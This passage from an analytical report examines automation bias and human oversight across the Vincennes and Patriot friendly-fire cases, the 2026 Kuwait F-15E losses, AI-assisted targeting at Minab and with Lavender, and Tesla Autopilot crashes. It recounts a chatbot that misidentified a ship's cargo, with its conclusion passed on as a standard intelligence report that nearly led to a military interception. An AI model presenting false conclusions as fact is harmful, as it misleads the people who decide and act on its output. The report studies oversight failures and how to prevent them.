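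The Vincennes crew also had reasons to expect a fighter. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and commanders had warned of an attack over the Fourth of July weekend. In the previous month, American ships in the area had issued 150 radio challenges to aircraft, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. Those figures leave out every airliner that nobody challenged, and at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through a single control centre in one week that July. A crew relying on the figures could easily conclude that a suspicious aircraft was almost never an airliner. Nobody had counted how often a late, low and silent aircraft from Bandar Abbas turned out to be an airliner, which was the information the crew needed.

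### What the Navy's investigators said about training

Fogarty judged the crew of the Vincennes adequately trained, except for an officer at an air-warfare console who had not finished his formal qualification. The Navy had given the ship its highest readiness ratings before it sailed. Rogers had moved the main air-warfare job to a more senior officer, the adviser who later failed to check the altitude. Crist thought this change had removed a useful double check, but he considered it a sound decision given what Rogers knew at the time.

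The ship had sailed five days after receiving its orders and missed two exercises that crews bound for the Gulf normally completed. But the crew had practised against aircraft, missiles and small boats, including an exercise in the Philippines where they had to pick out attacking aircraft among ordinary air traffic. It is therefore hard to blame the accident on a simple lack of practice.

Fogarty recommended that some of the drones in live missile exercises fly like airliners, with civilian transponder codes, close to simulated hostile targets. Crews would then practise holding fire as well as firing. He also asked the Navy to review how it trained people to use the transponder equipment.

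He also proposed making the task easier by showing altitude on the large screens and having the transponder's listening area follow the selected aircraft. If the second change worked, operators would no longer have to remember to move the area by hand, or be taught to do it. The investigation did not test any of these proposals, so the only evidence for them is that they match errors the crew made.

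### Patriot crews in 2003

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army crews made the opposite error with Patriot, a missile system used against aircraft and ballistic missiles. They followed the system when it was wrong. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorizes it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members, and later a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

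Much of the public account comes from John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory. He had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and reviewed the crews' performance for the Army in 2004. An Army board of inquiry also investigated, and he reports some of its conclusions.

The Patriot system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the crew fired on it in self-defence. According to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*, inquiries found failures on both sides. The Tornado's transponder did not identify it as friendly, and the Patriot crew lacked sufficient training and a piece of equipment that might have prevented the shootdown. Even a crew that understood the display perfectly would have lacked some of the information it needed.

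*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the second shootdown. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before anything was fired, so they put the launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile on the display. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the battery was in automatic mode and fired as soon as a launcher became ready. There was no missile to intercept, and the interceptor hit the F/A-18.

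Hawley thinks the director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. A lesson on the modes could have corrected a gap in his knowledge, but if he forgot, a warning on the screen when he gave the order might have been more useful.

Hawley had earlier written, in *Armed Forces Journal*'s *Not by widgets alone* (2011), that Patriot had misclassified the F/A-18 itself as a ballistic missile. The difference matters for anyone designing an exercise, because the crew in that version needed to ask whether a real object had the wrong label, rather than whether there was an object at all. In the later version, they may never have known that an F/A-18 was nearby.

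### Hawley's diagnosis

Hawley argued that the Army had taught the crews to trust the system, and he did not put most of the blame on them. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little chance of hitting a friendly aircraft by mistake. Patriot worked in a much more crowded sky. The Army originally told crews not to use automatic mode, but ballistic missiles left too little time for people to manage every step, and Patriot units used the mode against Iraqi missiles in 1991. Hawley says the Army came home overconfident. It then gave crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people.

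By 2003, crews spent long shifts watching a system they believed was reliable. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's review, described the work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He worried about poor vigilance and unwarranted trust in the automation. The crews' seemingly complacent checking habits were partly a result of official policy, and Hawley writes that the crews did what the Army had trained them to do.

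According to Hawley, the Army's board also criticized the training for relying on rote drills. Drills teach a crew to carry out a known procedure quickly but give little practice in deciding whether the procedure fits the situation. The Army used successful drills as evidence that a crew was ready. Hawley compared crews trained this way to the software, which also coped badly with cases its designers had not expected. He wanted crews to develop expertise, meaning enough technical and tactical knowledge to think critically about a new situation. That takes years, and the Army's normal personnel rotation often moved people on before they had it.

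His explanation fits the events as he describes them, but he was not a neutral observer. He had warned the Army about automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper, and he later worked on the remedies. He recalls a senior technical specialist on the Army's investigation telling him that he had predicted everything that went wrong in that paper. The early warning makes his diagnosis more credible than one made afterwards. It doesn't show how much each cause contributed, because drills, trust, inexperience and the missing equipment could each have helped cause the same accident.

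### Retraining after the shootdowns

The main recommendations from Hawley's team in 2004 were that the Army should redesign the operator's role to give people real control over decisions to fire, and that it should reconsider how much expertise crews needed. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, agreed. It wanted operators more closely involved in each engagement and asked for training on confusing scenarios with unannounced surprises.

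Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, turned this into a more detailed programme. For routine operations, they asked the Army to:

- analyse what the job actually requires
- improve the training scenarios and how instructors deliver them
- set clear performance standards
- allow enough time for crews to reach them
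- provide qualified instructors
- give crews proper feedback after each exercise.

Crews needed that foundation before they could learn to cope with unreliable automation and unfamiliar situations. The three researchers doubted this would happen unless the Army changed its training time, teaching and career structure, and trainees wanted to become air-defence professionals.

The Army added incidents like those of 2003 to its courses and taught trainees how to question Patriot's classification of a target. It also added a control called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent before the system engages a target. Hawley's team found that the design work and the training were less separate than it had expected, because each change in the controls altered how crews used the system, and crews then needed more training.

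The team also ran a demonstration with people from an operational Patriot unit to find out what training based on deliberate practice would look like, how well it would work and how people would receive it. In deliberate practice, learners repeatedly work on specific skills with feedback, and here military experts taught them. Hawley reports in his Armed Forces Journal article that the results were positive on all three counts, but he gives no scores and mentions no comparison group. It is therefore unclear whether the trainees learned to reject false tracks or mostly became faster and more confident. The Army let units buy the additional training equipment but did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered the most important part.

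The later evidence is discouraging. After one trial, the Pentagon's director of operational testing concluded that operating Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. In 2017, Hawley wrote that courses were still not much longer and that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events did not follow the script. But crews had received additions to the old course, so their failures are weak evidence about whether the completely different course Hawley wanted would work. By 2017, Hawley himself had become more pessimistic and was no longer sure what "adequately trained" could mean for a person who supervises a nearly autonomous weapon.

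Some of the measures also made it harder to respond to real attacks. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get that approval. The rule prevented further friendly-fire shootdowns, but it did so by stopping almost all firing. Hawley says the decision effectively took Patriot out of the war, and that it was lucky no more missiles came. He also warns that operators who intervene too much could be overwhelmed by a large missile attack.

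### The Army, the Navy and the software

In *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), Lauren Kahn, Emelia Probasco and Ronnie Kinoshita compare the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis. They argue that organizations can use similar technology very differently, and that their doctrine, training and certification can make automation bias more or less likely. On their account, the Army encouraged crews to trust Patriot's automation, while the Navy put more emphasis on human judgement and on understanding the system.

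Hawley's observations give this some support. He lists nuclear submarines and aircraft-carrier decks among the organizations that stay reliable in dangerous conditions, and he says that Patriot units did not meet that standard. The Vincennes complicates the comparison, because its crew made the decision to fire themselves and had accurate data but still shot down an airliner. Slayton (2026) recalls in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* that the Navy also shot down one of its own F/A-18s over the Red Sea in December 2024 while trying to intercept Houthi missiles. A Navy that avoids automation bias can still make other errors, and a handful of accidents across two services is too few for a reliable comparison.

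The political scientist Jeffrey Ding puts more of the blame on procurement. In *Machine Failing*, he argues that accidents like these begin years earlier, when the military buys software through a process that gives operators little chance to tell developers what is wrong with it. Crews then have to use a confusing system and get blamed for the accidents that result.

In both cases, there is evidence that the equipment's design was part of the problem. On the Vincennes, an important number was missing from the main screens, and the transponder set could keep receiving signals from the wrong place. Crowe and the defense secretary visited a mock-up of the control room after the accident, and even to their inexperienced eyes it seemed that the captain needed a better way to separate crucial information from the rest. Patriot's automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence an engagement.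 Hawley describes a purchasing process in which the Pentagon fixes detailed requirements at the start and does most of its evaluation near the end, when there is rarely time or money for a redesign.

The Army–Navy comparison can't separate the two explanations, because the services differed in both software and training, as well as in where they operated and what threats they faced. A better test would compare crews with the same software but different training, or crews with the same training but different software. If organization is the main cause, the first comparison should show the larger difference, and if Ding is right, the second should. The Weapon Safe episode suggests that the answer may depend on the combination of software and training, since people still had to know how to use the safer control.

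It matters whether design or lack of skill better explains the accidents, because training is often cheaper than fixing the design. An army that treats a design fault as a lack of skill can keep retraining crews while leaving the fault in place. But better software would not have given the Patriot crews more experience or made the Vincennes officers look at a readout that was already correct.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

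Little can be concluded from the most recent large case without records like those from the Vincennes. Three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait on the morning of 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran, and all six crew members survived. That day, CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the loss to Kuwaiti air defences and said the cause was under investigation.

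Many people first suspected a missile battery on the ground. The Wall Street Journal then reported, citing three people familiar with the initial reports, that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter had shot down all three F-15Es. TWZ, in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles*, could not confirm this independently but thought the damage to one aircraft was consistent with it. In June, CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026) also attributed the shootdown to a Kuwaiti fighter, again citing unnamed sources. By September, American congressional researchers had listed the three aircraft as friendly-fire losses, according to Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026).

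The evidence is now much stronger for the fighter account than for the missile-battery account. But no investigation findings appear to have become public by early December 2026, so there is still no official explanation of why the pilot fired.

Aktuálně.cz's *Drahý omyl nad Kuvajtem. Tři americké F-15 sestřelil jediný pilot spojenecké stíhačky* reports that a single allied fighter pilot shot down three American F-15Es over Kuwait. According to the article, investigators in March were examining whether the identification signals worked, whether the Kuwaitis knew the F-15Es' planned routes, whether the two sides could communicate, and whether radio interference had played a part. Kuwaiti forces were on high alert because an Iranian drone had just killed six American soldiers at a port in the country. The article reports that the F-15Es were detected by radar and assessed as a threat, but it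 doesn't establish whether a person or a computer made that assessment, or what the pilot saw on his display.

The Aviationist's *Unverified Video Showing Kuwaiti F/A-18 Engaging U.S. F-15E Raises New Questions* (2026) notes that, if the video is genuine, the Kuwaiti pilot was close enough to at least one F-15E that he could probably have recognized it by eye. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, a former pilot says that an F-15E is hard to mistake for an Iranian aircraft, and that a missing identification signal would not by itself justify firing. The Kuwaiti pilot may have trusted a wrong label over what he saw, received a wrong instruction from the ground, or made a mistake that had nothing to do with automation. The case is therefore not yet evidence of over-reliance on automation, let alone evidence about AI.

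The 1988 Vincennes accident shows why early accounts call for caution. In the first days afterwards, Crowe told reporters that the airliner had been diving at 7,000 to 9,000 feet and was outside its usual corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* later compared these statements with Fogarty's findings, which contradicted both. The early account had repeated what the crew believed, and investigators needed the tapes to correct it.

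### Rates and missed alternatives

Hawley counted 11 engagements by American Patriot units in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Nine were successful engagements of ballistic missiles, and the other two were against friendly aircraft, the Tornado and the F/A-18. Those two are an alarming 18 per cent of the engagements, but that percentage is not the probability that a Patriot crew misreads its display.

With only 11 engagements, the percentage is very uncertain. If the engagements were independent, a 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 2 to 52 per cent. The percentage also depends on how many missiles Iraq fired, so equally skilled crews could have had very different results. If Patriot units had engaged 90 missiles and made the same two mistakes, friendly aircraft would have accounted for 2 of 92 engagements, or about 2 per cent. If they had made those mistakes with no missiles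 to engage, the figure would have been 100 per cent.

A list of engagements does not show how often Patriot crews wrongly fired or wrongly held fire, because it leaves out the friendly aircraft they tracked and left alone and the real missiles they could have engaged but did not. Hawley similarly says that specialists in his field are good at predicting the kinds of errors people will make with automation but very weak at predicting when or how often they will make them.

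Investigators also start from a disaster, so they tend to find habits that are just as common on ordinary days. The adviser on the Vincennes trusted a colleague's report without checking it. Crowe argued that officers in combat have to do this, because nobody can verify every number. Most such reports are correct, and investigators never hear about them. To find out whether unchecked reports make accidents more likely, researchers would have to observe how often crews check them when nothing goes wrong.

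It is even harder to say what would have prevented a particular accident. The senior officers who examined the Vincennes case disagreed about this despite having the same evidence. Crist thought the false report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that this one report was decisive. He also believed the crew would probably have acted the same way without the F-14 identification, because the aircraft would still have been an unidentified contact that flew towards the ship and ignored its warnings. If he was right, training the crew to read altitudes and transponder codes correctly might not have saved Flight 655.

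The Army's board faced the same problem when it recommended a reprimand for the Patriot tactical director. It believed that he had enough evidence to abort the missile after launch and had failed to do so. Hawley called this hindsight bias, since the board knew that the target was an F/A-18 and the director did not. The fairest way to settle such a dispute is to train comparable crews differently, then give them all the same false track without telling them how it ends, along with real missiles they should shoot down.

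## Reported cases from AI-assisted intelligence and targeting

Fogarty's team could compare the Vincennes crew's memories with the ship's data tapes. No comparable records are public for the recent cases in which analysts and commanders used AI. Most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed officials who spoke to journalists, and much of the coverage repeats a few original stories without independently confirming them.

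### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the American military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to stop the ship but called off the operation when officials found that an analyst had produced the report with a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the case for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

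Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* recounts the events as CNN's sources described them. Intelligence about the ship's cargo list came from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii, and a Special Operations Command analyst asked a chatbot to assess it. The chatbot combined public information with secret intelligence from intercepted communications and reached the wrong conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to write up this conclusion in the usual format of an intelligence report, and sent it to military officials.

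Four sources told CNN the military moved to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials looked at the intelligence more closely and discovered the chatbot's role.

Four sources are a fairly good basis for believing that the military prepared an operation, but the evidence about the error is thinner. Only one source called the report "entirely false", and CNN could not find out what the cargo was or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. Neither the Pacific command nor the Pentagon answered CNN's questions. Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, then asked for inspectors general to investigate. According to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, their letter mentioned a "potential"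 hallucination (a falsehood that an AI system presents as fact), and the material they released did not independently establish that one had occurred.

The retellings also differ on who combined the public and secret information, which matters for prevention. In the Israel National News version, the chatbot did. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that the analyst fed it the mixture. An analyst who supplied the material could have checked the answer against it. If the chatbot retrieved the material itself, the analyst may never have seen the intercept that led to the wrong answer, and would have needed a list of sources to check it.

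### How the format hid the chatbot

The second use of AI probably did more than the first to pass the error on. The analyst knew that the conclusion came from a chatbot, but people further along received a standard intelligence report, which Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, following CNN, describes as the kind of document that military officials trust. They had some reason to trust it, because for years producing such a report took a person who had gone through the material, and the format was indirect evidence of that work. AI can now produce a report in the same format without anyone going through the material.

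The later readers were therefore operators too, but apparently nobody had told them that they were checking an AI's output. A reader in that position can trust ordinary intelligence reports the right amount and still trust this one far too much. A course on how chatbots fail would have helped the analyst more than it would have helped these readers, because they had no cue to apply it.

In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, Keating (2026) contrasts the episode with the best-known example of a person overruling a military computer. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided that a computerized warning of an American missile launch was false and did not pass it on. Petrov knew the warning came from a computer, so he could ask whether the computer was wrong.

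An invented example shows how much labeling chatbot reports could help. Suppose an officer receives 100 reports. Analysts wrote 80 of them in the usual way, and 4 of those are wrong. The other 20 are unverified chatbot conclusions in the same format, and 6 of those are wrong. The officer has time to check 20, and a check always reveals any error. If she picks 20 at random, she will find 2 of the 10 errors on average. If the chatbot reports are labeled, she can check all of them and find 6. But if she discards all the labeled reports instead, she loses 14 correct reports to avoid 6 wrong ones, and one of the 14 might concern a ship that really is carrying weapons components.

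A label would also have to show what checks were done. Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China* reports intelligence experts' view that different parts of the government use different tools under different orders, with no common standard for verifying their output. "AI-assisted" could then mean that a chatbot corrected the grammar or supplied the central claim.

Keating calls the incident an apparent textbook example of automation bias. He may be right, but he acknowledges that CNN's story does not explain exactly how the analyst used the AI. TechRadar's *It almost started a war* notes that nobody has disclosed which verification procedures the military applied, or whether the analyst knew that the chatbot had introduced a wrong interpretation. The analyst may have skipped the check, missed the error while checking, or had no time to check. Some of CNN's sources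 thought AI had put pressure on analysts to produce reports faster, and that younger analysts questioned the tools too little. These are informed impressions, with no count of errors by analysts' age or deadline to support them.

People also made this kind of mistake before chatbots. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs a wargaming programme at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to ask where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to feel confident in an assessment and harder to see what it is based on.

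The Indian Express credits more experienced analysts with catching the error by checking the underlying information, but it is also unclear why they checked. If every boarding requires such a check, the safeguard worked, though very late, but if somebody just happened to be curious, the next false report could get through.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, American missiles struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) cites the news outlet Drop Site News's count of at least 156 dead, 120 of them children. Other reports put the number of children slightly higher. President Trump at first suggested that Iran was responsible, but NPR later confirmed that a preliminary Pentagon investigation had found the United States responsible.

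The Pentagon's full findings are still secret. *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, an October Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, reported that officials had nearly finished the investigation months earlier but intended to withhold the report until after the elections. The report does not appear to have been released by early December. A UN-backed fact-finding mission has reported reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. That finding concerns legal responsibility and does not establish how the reviewers used their software.

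The most detailed account of the Pentagon inquiry comes from officials who described it to Bloomberg in September. According to The New Indian Express's summary of their account, *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, the school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian military compound. Walls and separate entrances later divided it from the base, and satellite images showed a playground and sports markings years before the attack. An analyst noticed some of the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

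Diplomatic talks collapsed shortly before the war, and planners had to assess more than 1,000 potential targets within days. They used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps staff plan strikes. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders all reviewed the proposed strike, and confidence in the site's classification as military stayed high throughout. US Central Command had cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from that team looked at the site.

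No public evidence shows that AI nominated the school as a target, or that an operator misread a particular output about it. Lyngaas's sources in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* say that AI flagged potential targets elsewhere in the campaign. Maven may have affected the school's place in the order of strikes, but the claim that the site was military came from an old database entry.

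The closest thing to a reported misreading concerns the absence of a warning from Maven. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* repeats the officials' statement that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir denies any duty to vet the data or find flaws in the intelligence, and says that nothing shows its software caused the mistake. If Maven was not checking the age of the intelligence, staff could not infer from the absence of a warning that the database was current. Anyone who did so had a wrong mental model of the system, and the result would be an omission error. However, the officials described a general expectation and have not publicly identified a reviewer who approved the school as a target because Maven raised no warning.

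An earlier article, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, March 2026), cited former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. They blamed the people who compile target lists years in advance, and thought a closer look at the images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. A reviewer who noticed something odd could have asked for image-analysis software to compare old and new pictures, but it was unclear whether anyone had. In this account the staff used too little AI, while in the September account they relied on it too much. Both could be true if the staff trusted Maven to find outdated records and never ran the software that might have found them. Albergotti's conclusion that the early suspicion of AI had proved wrong now looks too strong, and his sources were mostly explaining how such reviews normally work.

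The accounts also disagree over whether anyone in command received a warning. Report's *Демократы в Сенате США потребовали расследовать ошибочный отчет ИИ о китайском судне* (2026) cites an earlier CNN story in which commanders ignored a warning that the intelligence was badly out of date. Bloomberg reported that the 2019 observations were in a separate system and never reached the targeting database. These may have been two different warnings. If commanders ignored one, connecting the databases would not have been enough to save the school.

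After the first reports that Central Command had used outdated data, lawmakers asked whether a human had verified the target, according to Military Times. Several people had reviewed it, but they seem to have started from the same wrong information. If five reviewers each caught half of all misclassified sites and worked from separate evidence, about 3 per cent of the errors would get past all five (0.5⁵). If all five checked only the same database entry, half of the errors could get through, as with a single reviewer.

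Good reviewers may also have been scarce. In The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, Jack Shanahan, the general who first directed the Pentagon's Project Maven, says a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also says that targeting declined as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the work.

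Palantir has since built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. Whether they help depends partly on how reviewers respond to them. For example, if 10 of 1,000 targets are misclassified and reviewers catch half of the errors without a tool, 5 remain. If a tool catches 80 per cent of the errors and the reviewers, now less careful, catch only a tenth of the rest, 1.8 remain on average. If the tool catches only 40 per cent and the reviewers again catch a tenth of the rest, 5.4 remain on average, slightly more than without the tool.

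### Lavender and Gospel

The reports about Israel's systems claim more directly that people approved an AI's choices with very little checking. In April 2024, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* described a system called Lavender that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. According to Keating, the magazine reported that soldiers often served as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender early in the war, although the system made errors as much as 10 per cent of the time. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The magazine had earlier described a second system, Gospel, which recommends buildings and other structures as targets.

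The Israeli military denied the central claim, saying it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who was one. It said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that analysts had to examine each target independently. The six officers were describing their own work, so they were better placed than outsiders to know about it, but their accounts cannot establish how every unit behaved. The military had access to all the records but also an obvious interest in denying the story.

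The length of the 20-second check matters less than what the officer could learn from it. A quick look is reasonable if a colleague has already spent a day on independent evidence. But confirming that a target is male can only catch errors in which the target is a woman, so it could not show even a conscientious officer that Lavender had marked the wrong man. The two sides mainly disagree about what happened before the check. Records of who opened which evidence, and how many recommendations they rejected, could settle much of that disagreement, but the military has not published them.

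### How Maven changes the work

Before software like Maven, staff planning a strike had to collect images, intercepts and documents from separate systems. According to Albergotti, they can now plan one by clicking and dragging within a single program, in minutes rather than hours or days. Maven can suggest targets, help rank them and recommend munitions, and language models such as Anthropic's Claude scan and summarize documents for it, so the operator's work shifts from gathering toward reviewing.

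Gathering intelligence was slow, but it made people look at the raw material. Someone who spends an afternoon assembling pictures of a compound may notice a playground without being told to look for one, while someone who receives a finished summary has to decide to go back to the pictures. Bainbridge's worry about control rooms also applies here, because people who only review finished work get less practice at the task they are supposed to check.

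How commanders use the time that software saves determines whether checking improves. Suppose gathering the evidence for a target takes four hours and reviewing it takes 20 minutes, so a planner can complete nine targets in 40 working hours. If software cuts the gathering to five minutes, the planner can review the same nine targets for more than four hours each, or handle 96 targets with the original 20-minute review. If commanders ask for 200 targets, only seven minutes remain for each review. In that case the software has increased the planner's workload, even though no step has become harder.

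According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, a thousand strikes in 24 hours leave about 86 seconds for each targeting decision. That figure applies to one person making every decision in turn on the day of the attack. If, hypothetically, 20 teams had shared the work over the three preceding days and nights, each target would have had about 86 minutes. The actual staffing and hours are not public, so nobody outside the military can say how long the reviewers spent on the school.

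The same commentary describes a problem that more review time would not solve. A system that ranks targets determines which ones a commander never sees, so the commander can carefully examine every item on the list and still have no way to tell that the software left out a better option.

### Approval and control

On 16 September 2026, two days before CNN published its story about the ship, a congressional human rights commission held a hearing on military AI. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that the witnesses warned human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. The hearing notice, Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, including people from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie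 Endowment, but none representing the Pentagon.

Military leaders defend the use of AI on two main grounds. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that AI helps staff process vast amounts of information while humans keep the final authority over what to attack and when. Officials also argue that the United States must adopt AI quickly because it might one day have to fight China or another opponent that could otherwise stay ahead.

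The witnesses are right that approval is weak evidence of control. It shows that someone had the authority to refuse, but not that they noticed the relevant information, understood it or could judge it independently. Several people with that authority reviewed the Minab strike, and none of them corrected the false classification. These cases cannot show that most approvals are given without real control, but the witnesses' warning does not depend on that claim.

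The case for speed is strongest when a target is moving or about to fire. A mobile missile launcher may be gone in ten minutes, and a commander who waits for certainty may let it kill people. The case is much weaker for a building that has stood for years. Planners may have good reasons to strike many fixed sites at once, before the enemy can respond, but they can compare the satellite images long before the war begins. If the September account is right, the military had years to correct the record on the school and then gave its reviewers only days.

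*War on the Rocks* proposes using some of the time AI saves for oversight, for example by having a second AI system challenge each recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. This could find errors that tired people miss. But the second system would need separate evidence. With only the targeting database, it would probably also have classified the school as a military site. The commentary also concedes that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saves.

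To demonstrate control, a military could deliberately mix outdated records with sound ones in its exercises and count how many of each the reviewers reject. No public account of Minab, Lavender or the Chinese ship includes such a count.

### The checks that nobody reports

Journalists hear about wrong outputs that kill people or nearly start a fight, but they seldom hear about a chatbot's wrong answer that an analyst deletes after checking the source. The case of the Chinese ship is an exception because the error was caught only after aircraft were already in the air.

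People may have caught a very large number of these errors without any public report. According to the Pentagon, more than 1.3 million of its personnel used its GenAI.mil service in five months and entered tens of millions of prompts, TechRadar reports. If there were 20 million prompts and one in 10,000 produced a serious falsehood that could have reached a commander, there would be 2,000 such falsehoods. If people caught 99 per cent of them, 20 would get through, and if they caught half, 1,000 would. Either figure is compatible with a single CNN story, since most of the falsehoods that got through might do no visible harm or stay classified. One of CNN's sources said that similar hallucinations had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence agencies, but the published accounts don't include a number.

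The opposite error, distrusting a correct output, is even harder to see from outside. If an officer distrusts a correct AI-assisted report and lets a weapons shipment pass, probably nobody will learn that the report was right. Press coverage therefore tends to make over-reliance look like the only problem. After a scandal, commanders may demand extra checks on everything, and reporters would be unlikely to learn how many correct warnings arrived too late as a result.

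The military could count some of these events itself, but how widely it plans to do so is unclear. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a review of 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KIOS's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the systems after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten are too few to represent the rest. Continuous monitoring could show how well operators check the systems' outputs only if it recorded which outputs they rejected and whether they were right to reject them.

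## Records of drivers, pilots, doctors and software users at work

Most experiments on automation last an hour or two, but a driver or a doctor may use the same system for years. Records of ordinary use show that people usually check the system's output less over time. They do so because of warranted trust, complacency, lost skill or a combination of these.

Trust is warranted when people have learned that the system rarely fails in their conditions and so check it less. Complacent people check less than they should. People who have lost skill may check as often as before but no longer recognize errors. For example, someone who uses machine translation every day may miss a mistake because the output is so reliable that reading it closely isn't worth the time, because he skims contracts he ought to read closely, or because his French has got worse.

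Two measurements would help considerably to distinguish these explanations. The first is how much people check the system compared with how often it is wrong. If their trust is warranted, they should check more where errors are more common. The second is how well people do the task without the system when they are trying their best. Complacent people should do about as well as they used to, but people who have lost skill should do worse. Researchers have rarely collected both measurements for the same people.

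### Drivers and Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot steers within a lane and keeps a set distance from the car in front, while the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. In April 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator, closed an investigation of the system. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) covers 956 reported crashes. The investigators excluded 489 of them, for reasons such as insufficient data or the other vehicle being at fault, and sorted the remaining 467 into three groups.

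| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver had time to respond to | 211 |
| The car left the road in slippery conditions | 145 |
| The car left the road after the driver accidentally switched off the automatic steering | 111 |

At least 13 of these crashes were fatal. Some drivers in the last group may have thought the car was still steering, which would be mode confusion rather than inattention.

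The 211 frontal collisions are better evidence that drivers were not watching. Fortune (2022) reported an earlier finding from the same investigation that, in crashes with video, the driver should have been able to see the emergency vehicles for an average of eight seconds before impact. At 70 miles an hour, that is about 250 metres. Many drivers had their hands on the wheel, as Tesla required, and still did nothing. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's weak attention checks did not suit a system that did so much of the driving, and that drivers expected more of it than it could do.

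Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 and sent them a software update. According to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), the update made the visual alerts more prominent, added checks when drivers switched on the automated steering, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Drivers received a written summary, which they could skip, and no training. Almost 99 per cent of the cars had received the update by January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

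It is much less clear whether the update changed how people drive. NHTSA opened a second investigation, into whether the recall had worked, on the day it closed the first. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes in updated cars and concerns from the agency's preliminary tests. It also notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse that part. Without the updated cars' mileage, the 20 crashes don't show whether driving became safer or more dangerous. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion by early December 2026.

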